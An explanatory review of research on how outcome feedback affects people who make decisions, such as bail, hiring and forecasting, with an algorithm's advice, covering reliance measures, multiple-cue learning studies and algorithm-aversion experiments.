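# Outcome feedback for people who decide with algorithmic advice

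## What is outcome feedback, and what must it teach someone who has an algorithm's advice?

Outcome feedback is information a person receives about what happened after they decided a case, such as whether the patient recovered, the borrower repaid, or the new hire quit within a month. Some courts, hospitals, banks and firms give their staff an algorithm's prediction but leave the final decision to them, so staff have to judge the advice as well as the case. Seeing how past decisions turned out could help them get better at both, but how much it can help depends on what there is to learn.

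Bail is a good running example. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic city where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home before trial or stays in jail. The law allows the judge to weigh only the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. A short report gives the judge a score from 1 to 6 for each risk, along with a recommendation. One report shows a 5 for missing court and a 4 for new crime, and recommends releasing the defendant on condition that they check in with court staff in person. It also notes that the defendant is homeless and is charged with endangering children, and that a pretrial officer wants harsher treatment because of a threat to others, signs of mental illness and an earlier release on similar charges. The judge usually decides from this report before the hearing, which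 generally lasts less than five minutes.

The scores and the recommendation are *algorithmic advice*, meaning a prediction or recommendation from a statistical or AI system that a person may follow or not. The form of the advice can affect decisions. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations to risk predictions changed judges' bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

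An *override* is a final decision that differs from the recommendation. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

*Private information* means facts relevant to the case that the person has and the algorithm lacks. Here it includes the officer's warnings, which appear on the same page as the scores but aren't used to calculate them. Angelova and colleagues use the term more broadly, for anything the judge knows and the algorithm does not use, including whether the local football team won that week. A judge may well be unable to tell which of these things help her and which add noise, and outcomes are one way to find out.

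A judge may override an algorithm for reasons other than private information. She can agree with it about who is riskier than whom and still detain more people than it recommends because she tolerates less risk. She can learn from outcomes whether she misjudged the risk, but not how much risk a city should accept to keep people out of jail.

### Three kinds of feedback

Suppose the judge releases the defendant in March. In June the court tells her that he missed his hearing. That is outcome feedback, one case at a time. (Had she detained him, there would have been no hearing for him to skip, a problem that a later section takes up.)

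A *performance summary* adds up a person's outcomes over many past cases, often with a benchmark for comparison. In an invented example, a judge reads that she released 60 people last year against a recommendation to detain them, and that 21 of them (35%) missed court or were arrested again. The summary also gives the rate for her colleagues' comparable releases, which was 25%.

*Cognitive feedback* is about the judging itself. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, divide it into three parts, which carry over to bail like this:

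- Task information describes how the evidence relates to outcomes: an out-of-state address, say, predicts missed hearings only weakly.
- Cognitive information describes how the person uses the evidence: this judge treats an out-of-state address as a serious warning.
- Functional validity information describes how well the two match, for example how closely her predictions track what defendants go on to do.

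The address is a realistic example, since Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges in the city they studied gave it too much weight. Task information seems to be more useful than cognitive information. When Balzer and colleagues had 133 undergraduates predict baseball teams' wins, students given task information did better than those given no feedback. Cognitive information alone did not help, and adding it to task information brought no further improvement.

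### Two averages are not enough

Someone who has an algorithm's advice must learn how accurate their own judgments are, how accurate the algorithm is, and in which cases they are more accurate than the algorithm. The last is by far the hardest to learn, and it can't be worked out from the other two.

In an invented example, the judge handles 200 cases, half of them routine and half with some private information in the file. For each case we know her first view, the algorithm's recommendation and, unlike in a real bail court, which decision would have been right.

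| | Routine file | File with private information | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Algorithm is right | 90 | 60 | 150 (75%) |
| Judge's first view is right | 70 | 70 | 140 (70%) |
| The two disagree | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Disagreements where the algorithm is right | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Disagreements where the judge is right | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Suppose the judge knows both averages exactly, 70% for herself and 75% for the algorithm. She reasonably concludes that she should follow it often but not always, and she overrides it in 30 of the 60 disagreements. If those are the 30 files with private information, she gets 160 of the 200 cases right, more than she or the algorithm would get alone. If they are the 30 routine files, she gets 130 right, fewer than if she had ignored the algorithm. Her *override accuracy*, the share of her overrides in which she was right and the algorithm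 wrong, is 20 out of 30 if she overrides in the files with private information and 5 out of 30 if she overrides in the routine ones. She cannot tell from the two averages which of these results she is getting.

People seem to struggle to recognize when an algorithm's advice would help them. In the experiment in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants who received an algorithm's risk assessment for every decision responded to it weakly and often failed to spot the cases where it would have helped them most. Professionals can have the same trouble. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges in the city they studied do worse than the algorithm when they override it.

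### Measuring how far people follow advice

Researchers need a number for how much advice moves someone, and a common one is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the judge first estimates a 20% chance of a missed hearing, the algorithm estimates 40%, and she settles on 25%. She has moved 5 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the algorithm's, so her weight of advice is 5/20 = 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. If she went past the advice to 45%, the value would be 1.25, and if she moved away from it to 15%, it would be −0.25. Researchers often change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, as *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) did when measuring how far people followed a chatbot's answer to a problem about monthly payments. When the first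 estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

A first estimate, made before seeing the advice, shows how far the advice moved someone. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that a final answer close to the advice may come from someone who moved a long way or from someone who was already there. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation on cash bail. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases when the judge saw it, and in about 70% when the judge did not. Most of the 75% therefore reflects decisions the judge would have made anyway, rather than reliance on the algorithm.

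However, an algorithm's past advice can influence people's first estimates. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, people who saw the advice constantly began to imitate the algorithm's past predictions in the estimates they made before seeing its new prediction. After enough exposure, the weight of advice understates the algorithm's influence because the first estimate already partly reflects it.

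The formula's bigger limitation is that it does not include the outcome. The judge who raised her estimate from 20% to 25% raised it too little if 40% of similar defendants miss court, and should not have raised it at all if 20% do. A training programme that raises the average weight of advice from 0.25 to 0.5 has therefore improved decisions only if the extra movement came in cases where the advice was better than the first estimate. The same increase could just as easily have come from people moving toward advice that was worse than their first estimate.

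*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. Neither count shows whether the person or the AI was right. Newer measures use cases where exactly one of them was right at the start, and count how often people switched to correct advice or kept their own correct answer. This is much closer to what a judge needs to learn. But Raees and Papangelis note that most of these studies score each interaction separately, and few follow how reliance develops over time, which is what feedback is supposed to change.

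### Good decisions with bad outcomes

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two definitions of appropriate reliance on advice, outcome-graded and strategy-graded. Following advice is appropriate under the outcome-graded definition if the advice turns out to be correct, and under the strategy-graded definition if, at the time, the AI could be expected to do better than the person.

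Judging trust in an algorithm by the outcome leads to odd verdicts. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, and the algorithm predicts that both will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By this standard, the lender was right to trust the algorithm about the first and wrong to trust it about the second, although nothing distinguished them beforehand. Similarly, if a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person should defer when unsure. Deferring is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong, but this standard would count it as a mistake.

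In the 200 bail cases, a judge who always picked whichever view later proved right would score 175, but she would have to know the future. If she has only the type of file to go on, the best she can score is 160. In the 15 cases that make up the difference, she picks the wrong view, dropping a correct view of her own in 5 and overriding correct advice in 10. These choices are errors when judged by outcome, but she made them by following the best rule available to her.

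A judge who releases a defendant in March may learn in June that he missed his hearing, but that doesn't show whether releasing him was reasonable given what the judge knew at the time. *Effects of different feedback types on information integration in repeated monetary gambles* describes the same problem in the laboratory. When the odds were around 60 to 40, participants often won after choosing the gamble with the lower expected value, so a win could make a poor choice look good. Feedback on whether they had chosen the better gamble was consistent, and they learned from it quickly. Courts can't easily give judges that kind of feedback, because nobody knows the true odds that a defendant will miss a hearing.

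Strategy-graded reliance needs an expectation, and Fok asks what information should go into it. Past averages alone can only support always deferring or never deferring, and neither policy lets the person and the algorithm together do better than the better of the two alone. To do that, the person has to use information about the particular case or recommendation. Dane County offers a plausible example. When the algorithm and the judge disagreed there, the algorithm was usually harsher, and it tended to recommend cash bail too often for people who would not have offended. A judge who had learned this might accept its recommendations to release without a deposit and examine its recommendations of cash bail more closely. The strategy still depends on sound estimates, so a judge who is wrong about her own accuracy can follow it faithfully and make worse decisions as a result.

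### What to compare the person with

The natural benchmarks for a person with advice are the person alone, the algorithm alone and the best possible combination of the two. Whether the person or the algorithm does better alone varies from place to place. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that in Dane County, unlike in the mid-Atlantic city, applying the recommendations automatically would have predicted missed hearings and new violent crime less well than the judge did. Showing the recommendations to the judge did not significantly improve decisions. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Angelova and colleagues compare judge and algorithm at the same release rate, while the Dane County analysis uses the recommendations as given, with their harsher cut-off. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the wider literature and concludes that such tools have so far had at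 most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the benchmarks to diagnose what went wrong. They define reliance as the probability that a person's final decision follows the AI when the AI and the person's own first view differ. Their baseline is the score of the person alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. Their upper benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both views and always picks the view more likely to be right. The difference between the baseline and the upper benchmark is the most that combining the person and the AI can add.

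They then split a person's shortfall from the upper benchmark into two parts:

- *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. To find it, they work out the best score anyone could reach while following the AI exactly as often as this person did, and subtract it from the upper benchmark.
- *Discrimination loss* is the rest. It comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

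In the bail example, the baseline is 75% and the upper benchmark is 80%, so combining the judge's decisions with the algorithm's advice can add up to 5 points. The judge who overrode the algorithm in routine files scored 65%, 15 points below the benchmark. She followed the algorithm in half of the disagreements, which is the ideal rate, so her reliance loss is zero and the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the algorithm more, or to trust it less, would not address that loss. A judge who always followed the algorithm would score 75%, and her 5-point shortfall would be all reliance loss.

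Guo and colleagues applied this to published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from the American law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. They followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance much less than accepting its answers on the wrong questions did. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two barely improved on the AI alone, which means that learning when to override the AI helps very little in such a task.

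These losses may be overstated, because the main analysis estimates the upper benchmark from the same outcomes it then scores. This pushes the benchmark towards the 175 of perfect hindsight rather than the 160 that a judge could reach. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper bound, and report that their conclusions held under a more conservative method.

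## How well do people learn from outcomes when no algorithm is involved?

A judge who overrides an algorithm relies partly on what she has learned from past cases. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how much people learn from outcomes without an algorithm, often with a laboratory task called *multiple-cue probability learning*. Participants see several pieces of evidence, called cues, predict an outcome from them, and then see the true answer. They repeat this, sometimes for hundreds of trials. Smedslund ran an early version in 1955, following experiments by Egon Brunswik. Kenneth Hammond in the United States, and Björkman and his student Brehmer in Sweden, later built long research programmes on the task.

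In an invented version, participants predict a salesperson's first-year sales from a test score, an interview grade and years of experience. The experimenter generates the true figure from a formula that the participants never see:

sales = 50 + 6 × test score + 2 × interview grade + 0 × years of experience + a random amount

The participants have to work out from the outcomes that the test matters most and that experience doesn't matter at all. The random amount makes this hard. Suppose someone has found the right weights, predicts sales of 120, and sees that actual sales were 95. The error is entirely due to chance, but it looks just like the error she would make by giving the test too much weight. If she then gives the test less weight, her later predictions will get worse.

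Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, describe what limits accuracy in tasks like this. The cues may predict the answer poorly, the person may weight them wrongly, and she may apply her own weights inconsistently. Researchers in Hammond's tradition put these limits into an equation, which for a task as simple as the sales example is roughly:

accuracy = predictability × match × consistency

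Each term is a correlation, so 1 is perfect. Accuracy is how closely her predictions track the true figures. Predictability is how closely the best weighting of the cues tracks the true figures. Match is how closely her weighting agrees with the best one, and consistency is how closely her predictions follow her own weighting. If predictability is 0.8 and she uses the best weights every time, her accuracy is 0.8. If her weights are right on average but vary from trial to trial, so that her consistency is 0.7, her accuracy drops to 0.56.

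Outcome feedback can make people less accurate. In *Negative effects of outcome-feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (1973), Hammond, Summers and Deane reported that people who already had a description of how the cues related to the answer did worse if they also saw the outcome of each trial. This could happen if they changed how they weighted the cues in response to random errors, since their weights were good to begin with and changing them could only reduce accuracy.

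Participants in such experiments at least know that there is a rule to find. Brehmer argued in a 1980 paper, *In one word: Not from experience*, that ordinary experience is much harder to learn from. In Einhorn and Hogarth's summary of his reasons, people may not know that there is anything to learn, or may not know what it is, and they often can't tell afterwards whether they have learned it. A manager whose new salesperson fails could blame the interview, the training, the sales territory or bad luck. She could separate these causes with an experiment, but Hammond pointed out that experiments are both the most powerful way to learn how one thing affects another and the least feasible. Most people rely instead on unaided intuition, which is easy to use but much less powerful.

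### How worthless judgment can produce good results

In a 1978 paper, Einhorn and Hogarth asked how people stay confident in judgments that have little or no validity. The question was practical because earlier studies had found that predictions in clinical settings often had low validity and sometimes none. They answered that people can get good results for reasons unrelated to their judgment and rarely see the cases that would reveal this.

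In an invented example, a manager hires 40 of 200 applicants for sales jobs, and her choices are no better than random. The job isn't very hard, and 60% of the applicants would succeed in it, so on average 24 of her 40 hires would succeed without any skill on her part.

The manager doesn't know that she is choosing at random. She believes in the people she hired, so she coaches them and gives them good territories. Suppose this help turns half of the 16 likely failures into successes. Then 32 of the 40 succeed, a success rate of 80%.

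| | Applicants | Would succeed without her help | Would succeed with her help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 40 | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) |
| Rejected | 160 | 96 (60%) | 128 (80%) |

The rejected applicants would have done just as well, but the manager never finds this out. She sees only one result in the table, that 32 of her 40 hires succeeded. She could reasonably take that as proof that she is a good judge of people.

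A manager with real skill can look much worse. Suppose a colleague hires 40 people for a job in which only 10% of applicants would succeed, and 12 of the 40 do. Her success rate is only 30%, but that is three times what she would get by choosing at random. Anyone who compared the two managers by success rate would promote the less skilled one.

Hiring selectively can also make a manager seem better at judging applicants than she is. Suppose that 60% of applicants would succeed, that her ratings correlate only 0.2 with later performance, and that both follow a bell curve. If she hires the top half of applicants, about 66% of her hires will succeed. If she hires only the top tenth, about 73% will, even though her judgment is no better.

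Memory probably makes the problem worse. In experiments with simulated opinion polls, Estes found that people stored outcomes as frequencies rather than probabilities. Einhorn and Hogarth note that turning a frequency into a probability requires considering the times the event did not happen, which people tend to ignore. The manager may remember her 32 successes vividly without comparing them with her 8 failures, let alone with the 160 people she turned away.

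Einhorn and Hogarth built a formal model of how people learn from outcomes and found that, under a wide range of conditions, people could become and remain overconfident in poor judgment. The model shows that outcomes can mislead people in this way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens to actual managers.

Knowing about the problem doesn't necessarily solve it. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. They tip well, perhaps only because of the service. He could find out by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but if his hunches are right this will cost him tips, so he may reasonably decide not to try it. The manager could run a similar experiment by hiring some of the applicants she wanted to reject and coaching them just as carefully.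 In the example, they would also succeed 80% of the time, and she would learn that her choices had added nothing.

### Kind and wicked environments

Hogarth later called situations where people learn well from experience *kind* learning environments, and those where they don't *wicked* ones. In a kind environment, feedback is prompt and representative of the cases a person has to judge, while in a wicked one it is late, missing or misleading.

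Weather forecasting is the usual example of a kind environment. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow finds out within a day whether it rained. She finds out on the days when she predicted dry weather as well, and her forecast has no effect on the rain. The hiring manager has none of these advantages. She waits months for an outcome, sees outcomes only for the people she hired, and changes those outcomes by coaching them. (Modern forecasters also work from computer models, so their record isn't a pure case of people learning unaided.)

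Reliable intuition requires a reasonably predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities. Even good feedback can't help when outcomes are unpredictable. A roulette player, for example, sees the result of every bet within a minute but never gets better at predicting the wheel. How confident people feel is a poor guide to whether either condition has been met.

The laboratory task is about as kind as a learning environment can be, because participants see every outcome immediately and their predictions don't affect it. Seeing outcomes still did harm in the experiment by Hammond and his colleagues. Prompt and complete feedback may therefore not be enough when the evidence is noisy, as it is for a bail judge, whose feedback is also wicked.

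### Telling people the pattern instead

An alternative is to give people task information, which tells them what the outcomes show overall, so that they don't have to infer it from one noisy case after another. The sales manager could read that the test deserves three times the weight of the interview grade (if both use the same scale) and that experience deserves none. In a 1989 review of earlier studies, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor judged that task information was the part of cognitive feedback that improved performance. The 1992 baseball experiment by Balzer and colleagues tested that idea directly and supported it.

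Extra feedback has the clearest advantage over outcomes alone when the cues and the answer are both numbers. In those tasks, it generally helps as long as it includes accurate information about how the cues relate to the answer.

Results were much less encouraging for tasks with yes-or-no cues and answers. In *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (1972), Castellan had 972 people work through 300 trials each. Some received periodic information about the task or their own performance in addition to the outcome of every trial. Castellan calculated this information from all their previous trials, from the last 10 or 20, or from both. None of the extra feedback improved performance, and every type lowered it except the percentage of correct answers, which was the closest thing in the experiment to a performance summary.

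Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, tried to explain why the two kinds of task gave such different results. In three experiments, they found that extra feedback could also help in yes-or-no tasks if it helped people infer *cue polarity*, meaning whether a cue makes the outcome more or less likely. Participants who knew the polarities seemed to simply add up the evidence for and against, even though the true pattern in the task was more complicated.

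This suggests that Castellan's result reflects the form of the cognitive feedback more than cognitive feedback in general. A manager may learn more from being told that frequent job changes count against an applicant than from a page of statistics that leaves her unsure whether they help or hurt. However, adding up simple pros and cons is of limited use to someone who has an algorithm, because many algorithms already do this more consistently than a person can. That person needs to recognize the unusual combinations of facts that the algorithm handles badly, and a list of which facts count for or against an applicant won't teach her those.

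### When feedback lowers performance

Hammond and Castellan found that feedback harmed performance in guessing games with noisy cues, and it lowers performance surprisingly often in other work too. Kluger and DeNisi collected the evidence in their 1996 meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. They counted any intervention that tells people how they performed a task, a much broader category than outcome feedback on predictions.

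Across 607 measured effects of feedback on performance, the average was d = 0.41, where *d* is the difference between people with and without feedback in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with feedback did better than about 66% of the people without it. But more than a third of the interventions made performance worse.

Some negative results would turn up by chance even if feedback always helped. The 607 effects come from 23,663 observations, or about 39 each. If feedback improved performance by 0.41 everywhere, a comparison of 39 people split between two groups would still come out negative about one time in ten. This is only a rough check, because smaller comparisons would come out negative more often, but Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that sampling error could not explain their result.

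A later review by CEBMa, the Center for Evidence-Based Management, cites both the 0.41 average and a larger one of 0.73, which the education researcher John Hattie obtained from 23 meta-analyses. It also reports that several meta-analyses found highly variable effects. A manager can't infer from either average that a particular feedback scheme will help her staff, so she has good reason to test it before relying on it.

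In *Feedback Interventions*, a shorter article on the same research, Kluger and DeNisi report that news of success and news of failure did not differ in effect on average. They think the effect of feedback depends on whether it directs a person's attention to the details of the task, to how hard she is trying, or to herself, including how she compares with other people. In their analysis, feedback became less effective as attention moved away from the task and toward the self.

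On this account, a manager who reads that interview grades barely predict sales can use that in her next decision. If she reads that her hires fail more often than her colleagues' hires, she may spend her effort worrying about her standing or defending her record. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary and tested it by comparing studies that differed in many ways, so the link with attention is less certain than the finding that feedback often backfires.

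## In experiments, does seeing outcomes improve decisions made with an algorithm?

In some experiments, people who saw outcomes came to rely less on an algorithm that was clearly better than they were. In others they came to rely on it more, but their accuracy improved much less than their reliance rose. This happened even though their learning problem seems easier than the one in Hammond's experiments, where participants had to work out how much each piece of evidence mattered. Someone with an algorithm only has to notice whether its predictions are closer to the truth than her own, and follow it if they are.

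Most of these experiments test only that simple lesson. The algorithm was more accurate than the participants and had the same information, so they could do well by following it every time. Participants who saw outcomes saw them right after each decision (a later section covers delays).

### Outcomes that turned people against a better rule

Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen. For each of 19 baseball seasons, participants saw three players and picked the one who had won the Most Valuable Player award. They knew each player's batting average, home runs, runs batted in and team standing. The researchers also told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball used this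 rule less than people who knew little. As a result, they got fewer answers right, but they were more confident.

Arkes and his colleagues suggested that outcome feedback does harm in such tasks because people switch strategies after a wrong answer. A rule that is right 75% of the time will be wrong in about 5 of 19 seasons, and each miss looks like a reason to try something else. A participant who switches can't easily tell that she has given up her best strategy. Trying harder doesn't seem to help either, since the team found that people who were more motivated to do well used the rule less.

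Another baseball experiment from 1986 supports the same conclusion. Twenty MBA students predicted how many games teams would win, with help from a statistical model that was more accurate than they were. Seeing outcomes moved their predictions further from the model's.

Sieck and Arkes later ran a larger test of outcome feedback. They asked 114 undergraduates to imagine being lawyers predicting whether potential jurors thought a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end his or her own life. The jurors were real people who had answered a national survey. Participants saw each juror's age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and view of sex before marriage. They made 120 predictions, took a short break and made 60 more. About half learned the juror's actual answer after each of the first 120 predictions. Nobody received this feedback during the last 60, which served as the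 test.

Some participants could also click a button to see what a statistical equation predicted. They knew that it had been right 77% of the time on the data behind it, and that it might do slightly worse on new people. (It was right 74% of the time on the jurors that Sieck and Arkes had set aside for the experiment.)

Seeing the 120 outcomes made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants with access to the equation were right on 65% of the test cases whether or not they had seen outcomes. Those who had seen outcomes looked at the equation in 30% of cases and the others in 43%, but this difference could be due to chance.

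Participants overestimated how often they were right when they disagreed with the equation. After the test, those who had seen no outcomes estimated that they had been right in 61% of their disagreements on average, and those who had seen outcomes estimated 49%. The averages that Sieck and Arkes report imply that the true figure was about 25% in both groups. That is no better than chance, because the equation was right 74% of the time, so someone who reversed its answers at random would be right in about 26% of those reversals. Many of the disagreements weren't deliberate overrides, because participants often hadn't looked at the equation's answer. Seeing outcomes made participants somewhat less confident in their disagreements, but it didn't make them disagree less often or more accurately.

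Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that seeing an algorithm's results could make people's decisions worse. They ran five studies with 2,367 participants, who chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model or on a human forecaster. In the first study, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how successful MBA students had been compared with their classmates. The participants and the model used the same data, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience.

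The researchers split participants at random into four groups. People in one group made 15 practice predictions, and after each they saw their own prediction, the model's prediction and the true answer. A second group saw only the model's results, a third saw only their own, and the fourth did no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

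The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen their own results alongside the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people chose between the model and another participant's predictions. They also found it in a task where participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, although human errors in that task were almost twice as large as the model's.

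Participants seem to have judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, people with no practice rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, and people who had seen only its results rated it at 2.49. Confidence in their own predictions differed less, even though their own errors had been larger. It was 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after seeing only their own results, a difference small enough to be chance.

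Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both their own results and the model's saw the model do better. The share was lower in the first study, where the sample sizes in Dietvorst and colleagues' tests imply that the model did better for 61 of 90 people (68%). About a third therefore saw that they had done at least as well as the model over 15 cases, so it was reasonable for them to choose their own predictions. That can't explain the whole effect, because in three of the four studies with a comparison group, even people who saw the model do better were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. In the fourth, the smaller of the two airline studies, the difference could have been due to chance.

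The experiment has an important limit as evidence about overrides, because participants made a single choice between using all of the model's predictions and using all of their own. They couldn't follow the model for most students and correct it for a few.

### Outcomes that raised reliance more than accuracy

In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) let people decide case by case how far to follow an algorithm's advice. They ran the experiment twice, with 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific, two websites where people do tasks for pay. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. For each couple, they saw both people's age and race, their ratings of each other on qualities such as intelligence and attractiveness, and how similar their interests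 were.

Participants first gave each of 12 couples a probability from 0% to 100% without help. They then went through the same couples again, saw an AI's prediction for each, and could revise their own. The first two couples were for practice. The AI was correct for about 79% of couples outside its training data, and was more accurate on average than the participants.

Three of the six conditions showed participants what had really happened after each revised prediction. Both with and without this feedback, one condition showed the AI's prediction alone, one added a chart of which facts mattered most to its predictions in general, and one added a chart of which facts mattered to its prediction for that couple. Participants made all their first predictions before they saw any outcome, so feedback could improve only their revisions, which makes the experiment a fairly clean test of how people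 use advice.

Outcome feedback increased the weight people gave the algorithm's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller, unreliable effects, and combining them with feedback had no detectable additional effect. Feedback had a weaker effect on accuracy. It reduced error by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and about 0.05 in the second, where the reduction was too small to distinguish from no effect.

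Ahn and colleagues looked for an explanation in the kinds of revision people made. Some people *overshot* the advice, giving it a weight above 1, and others moved away from it, giving it a weight below 0. Feedback made both of these extreme reactions more common:

| Share of predictions | No outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Overshot the advice | 8.48% | 21.34% |
| Moved away from the advice | 3.17% | 6.57% |
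| Either | 11.65% | 27.91% |

Most of this is not visible in an average weight of advice. Some of the increase came from people who went past the advice, and they partly offset the people who moved away from it. Researchers who limit the weight to between 0 and 1 would miss both reactions.

Ahn and colleagues argue that these reactions cancelled out much of the benefit of following the AI more. People with feedback made more predictions with small errors, as one would expect if they used good advice more, but also more with large errors. The argument is convincing for people who moved away from the advice, since their predictions got worse on average.

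It is less convincing for overshooting. In Ahn and colleagues' own analysis, the average benefit of advice kept growing until people had moved about twice as far as the advice suggested, so moderate overshooting didn't seem to hurt. This may be partly because they measured accuracy as the distance between the prediction and the outcome, counting a second date as 100% and no second date as 0%. That measure rewards exaggeration. If 70 out of 100 similar couples want a second date, predicting 70% for all of them gives an average error of 42 points, while predicting 100% gives only 30. Participants' pay depended on squared error, under which predicting 70% does better (0.21 against 0.30, where lower is better). Ahn and colleagues also ran checks with squared error, but their main measure is a poor guide to whether overshooting was a mistake.

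The measure may also explain why people overshot, since every outcome they saw was a plain yes or no. Someone who says 70% and then learns that the couple wanted to meet again may feel she should have said 100%. If she treats each outcome this way, she will learn to give extreme answers, even if the AI's more moderate ones describe the odds correctly. This is a guess, since the researchers didn't ask people why they went past the advice.

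### What people did after bad advice

The order of events matters too, because a participant who makes her own estimate before seeing the advice can later tell whether following it helped. Suppose she gives a couple a 30% chance of wanting another date, the AI gives 70%, and she moves up to 60%. When she learns that the couple didn't want another date, she can see that following the advice made her estimate worse.

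Ahn and colleagues found that people with feedback generally gave the AI more weight over time. But after learning that its advice had been bad, they gave it less weight in the next case, sometimes moved away from its prediction, and made larger errors. As one would expect, participants without feedback didn't reduce their reliance after bad advice, because they couldn't know it had been bad.

This is close to the strategy-switching that Arkes and his colleagues had in mind. An AI that is right 79% of the time will be wrong in about two cases out of ten, and a single miss is weak evidence of whether the next prediction will be good. People who react strongly to the latest case will abandon good advice several times in a long series. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and colleagues in which a system's failures affected trust more than its successes did, which would make this switching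 worse.

The link between bad advice and later errors is less certain than the link between bad advice and later reliance. Even without feedback, people made somewhat larger errors in the case after advice that had hurt them, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They couldn't have been reacting to an outcome they never saw, so some of the pattern may come from differences between participants or between couples. The pattern was much stronger with feedback.

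### Why the experiments disagree

Feedback increased reliance on the AI in the speed-dating experiments and reduced people's willingness to use the model in *Algorithm Aversion*. In both cases the algorithm was better than the participants. The size of its lead can't be the whole explanation, since people turned against the airline model even though it made about half as much error as they did. (Dietvorst and colleagues accept that some lead would be large enough to win people over, such as a model that was always exactly right.)

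A more likely explanation is that participants had different choices. In the speed-dating experiments, they could decide how much to follow the AI in each case, so after a bad prediction they could give it less weight without abandoning it. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* had to accept every prediction or none.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), supports this explanation. The researchers asked 288 people to predict how 20 high-school students had scored on a mathematics test, and told them all that a model's predictions missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule the model for 10 of the 20 students. In the group that could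 adjust each prediction, those who chose the model changed its predictions by only 4.7 percentiles on average.

In that experiment, people were told how accurate the model was but saw no outcomes until the end. In another study in the same paper, people received feedback and then decided whether to keep using the model. Those who had been able to adjust its predictions didn't lose confidence in it after it made mistakes, and were more willing to keep using it. People also performed better in the long run when their adjustments were limited. A little control may therefore stop people from overreacting to outcomes, although it doesn't teach them which predictions to adjust.

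The effect of seeing outcomes also depends on whether someone adds up the results for the participants. Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* who saw both sets of predictions could have worked out that the model was ahead, but only by keeping track of 15 pairs of errors in their heads. *Determinants of Decision Rule Use in a Production Planning Task* reports an experiment in which 157 people planned production in a simulated factory, with recommendations from a simple rule that vastly outperformed them. They tended to underestimate how useful the rule was. Some received feedback that compared their results with what they would have achieved by using the rule, and this feedback raised both their use of the rule and their performance.

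This feedback gives people more information than a list of outcomes because it includes the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened under the decision they didn't take. Researchers can provide it in a simulation because they know how the imaginary factory works, but a bail judge who detains a defendant can't learn how the defendant would have behaved if released.

People can still ignore a clear summary of their results. In their second experiment, Sieck and Arkes paid 148 people to do the juror task and showed them the outcome of each of the first 120 cases. Before the test, some participants also saw bar charts of how often they had been right and how confident they had been, both overall and separately for cases where they had agreed or disagreed with the equation. The charts had no detectable effect on accuracy, overconfidence or use of the equation.

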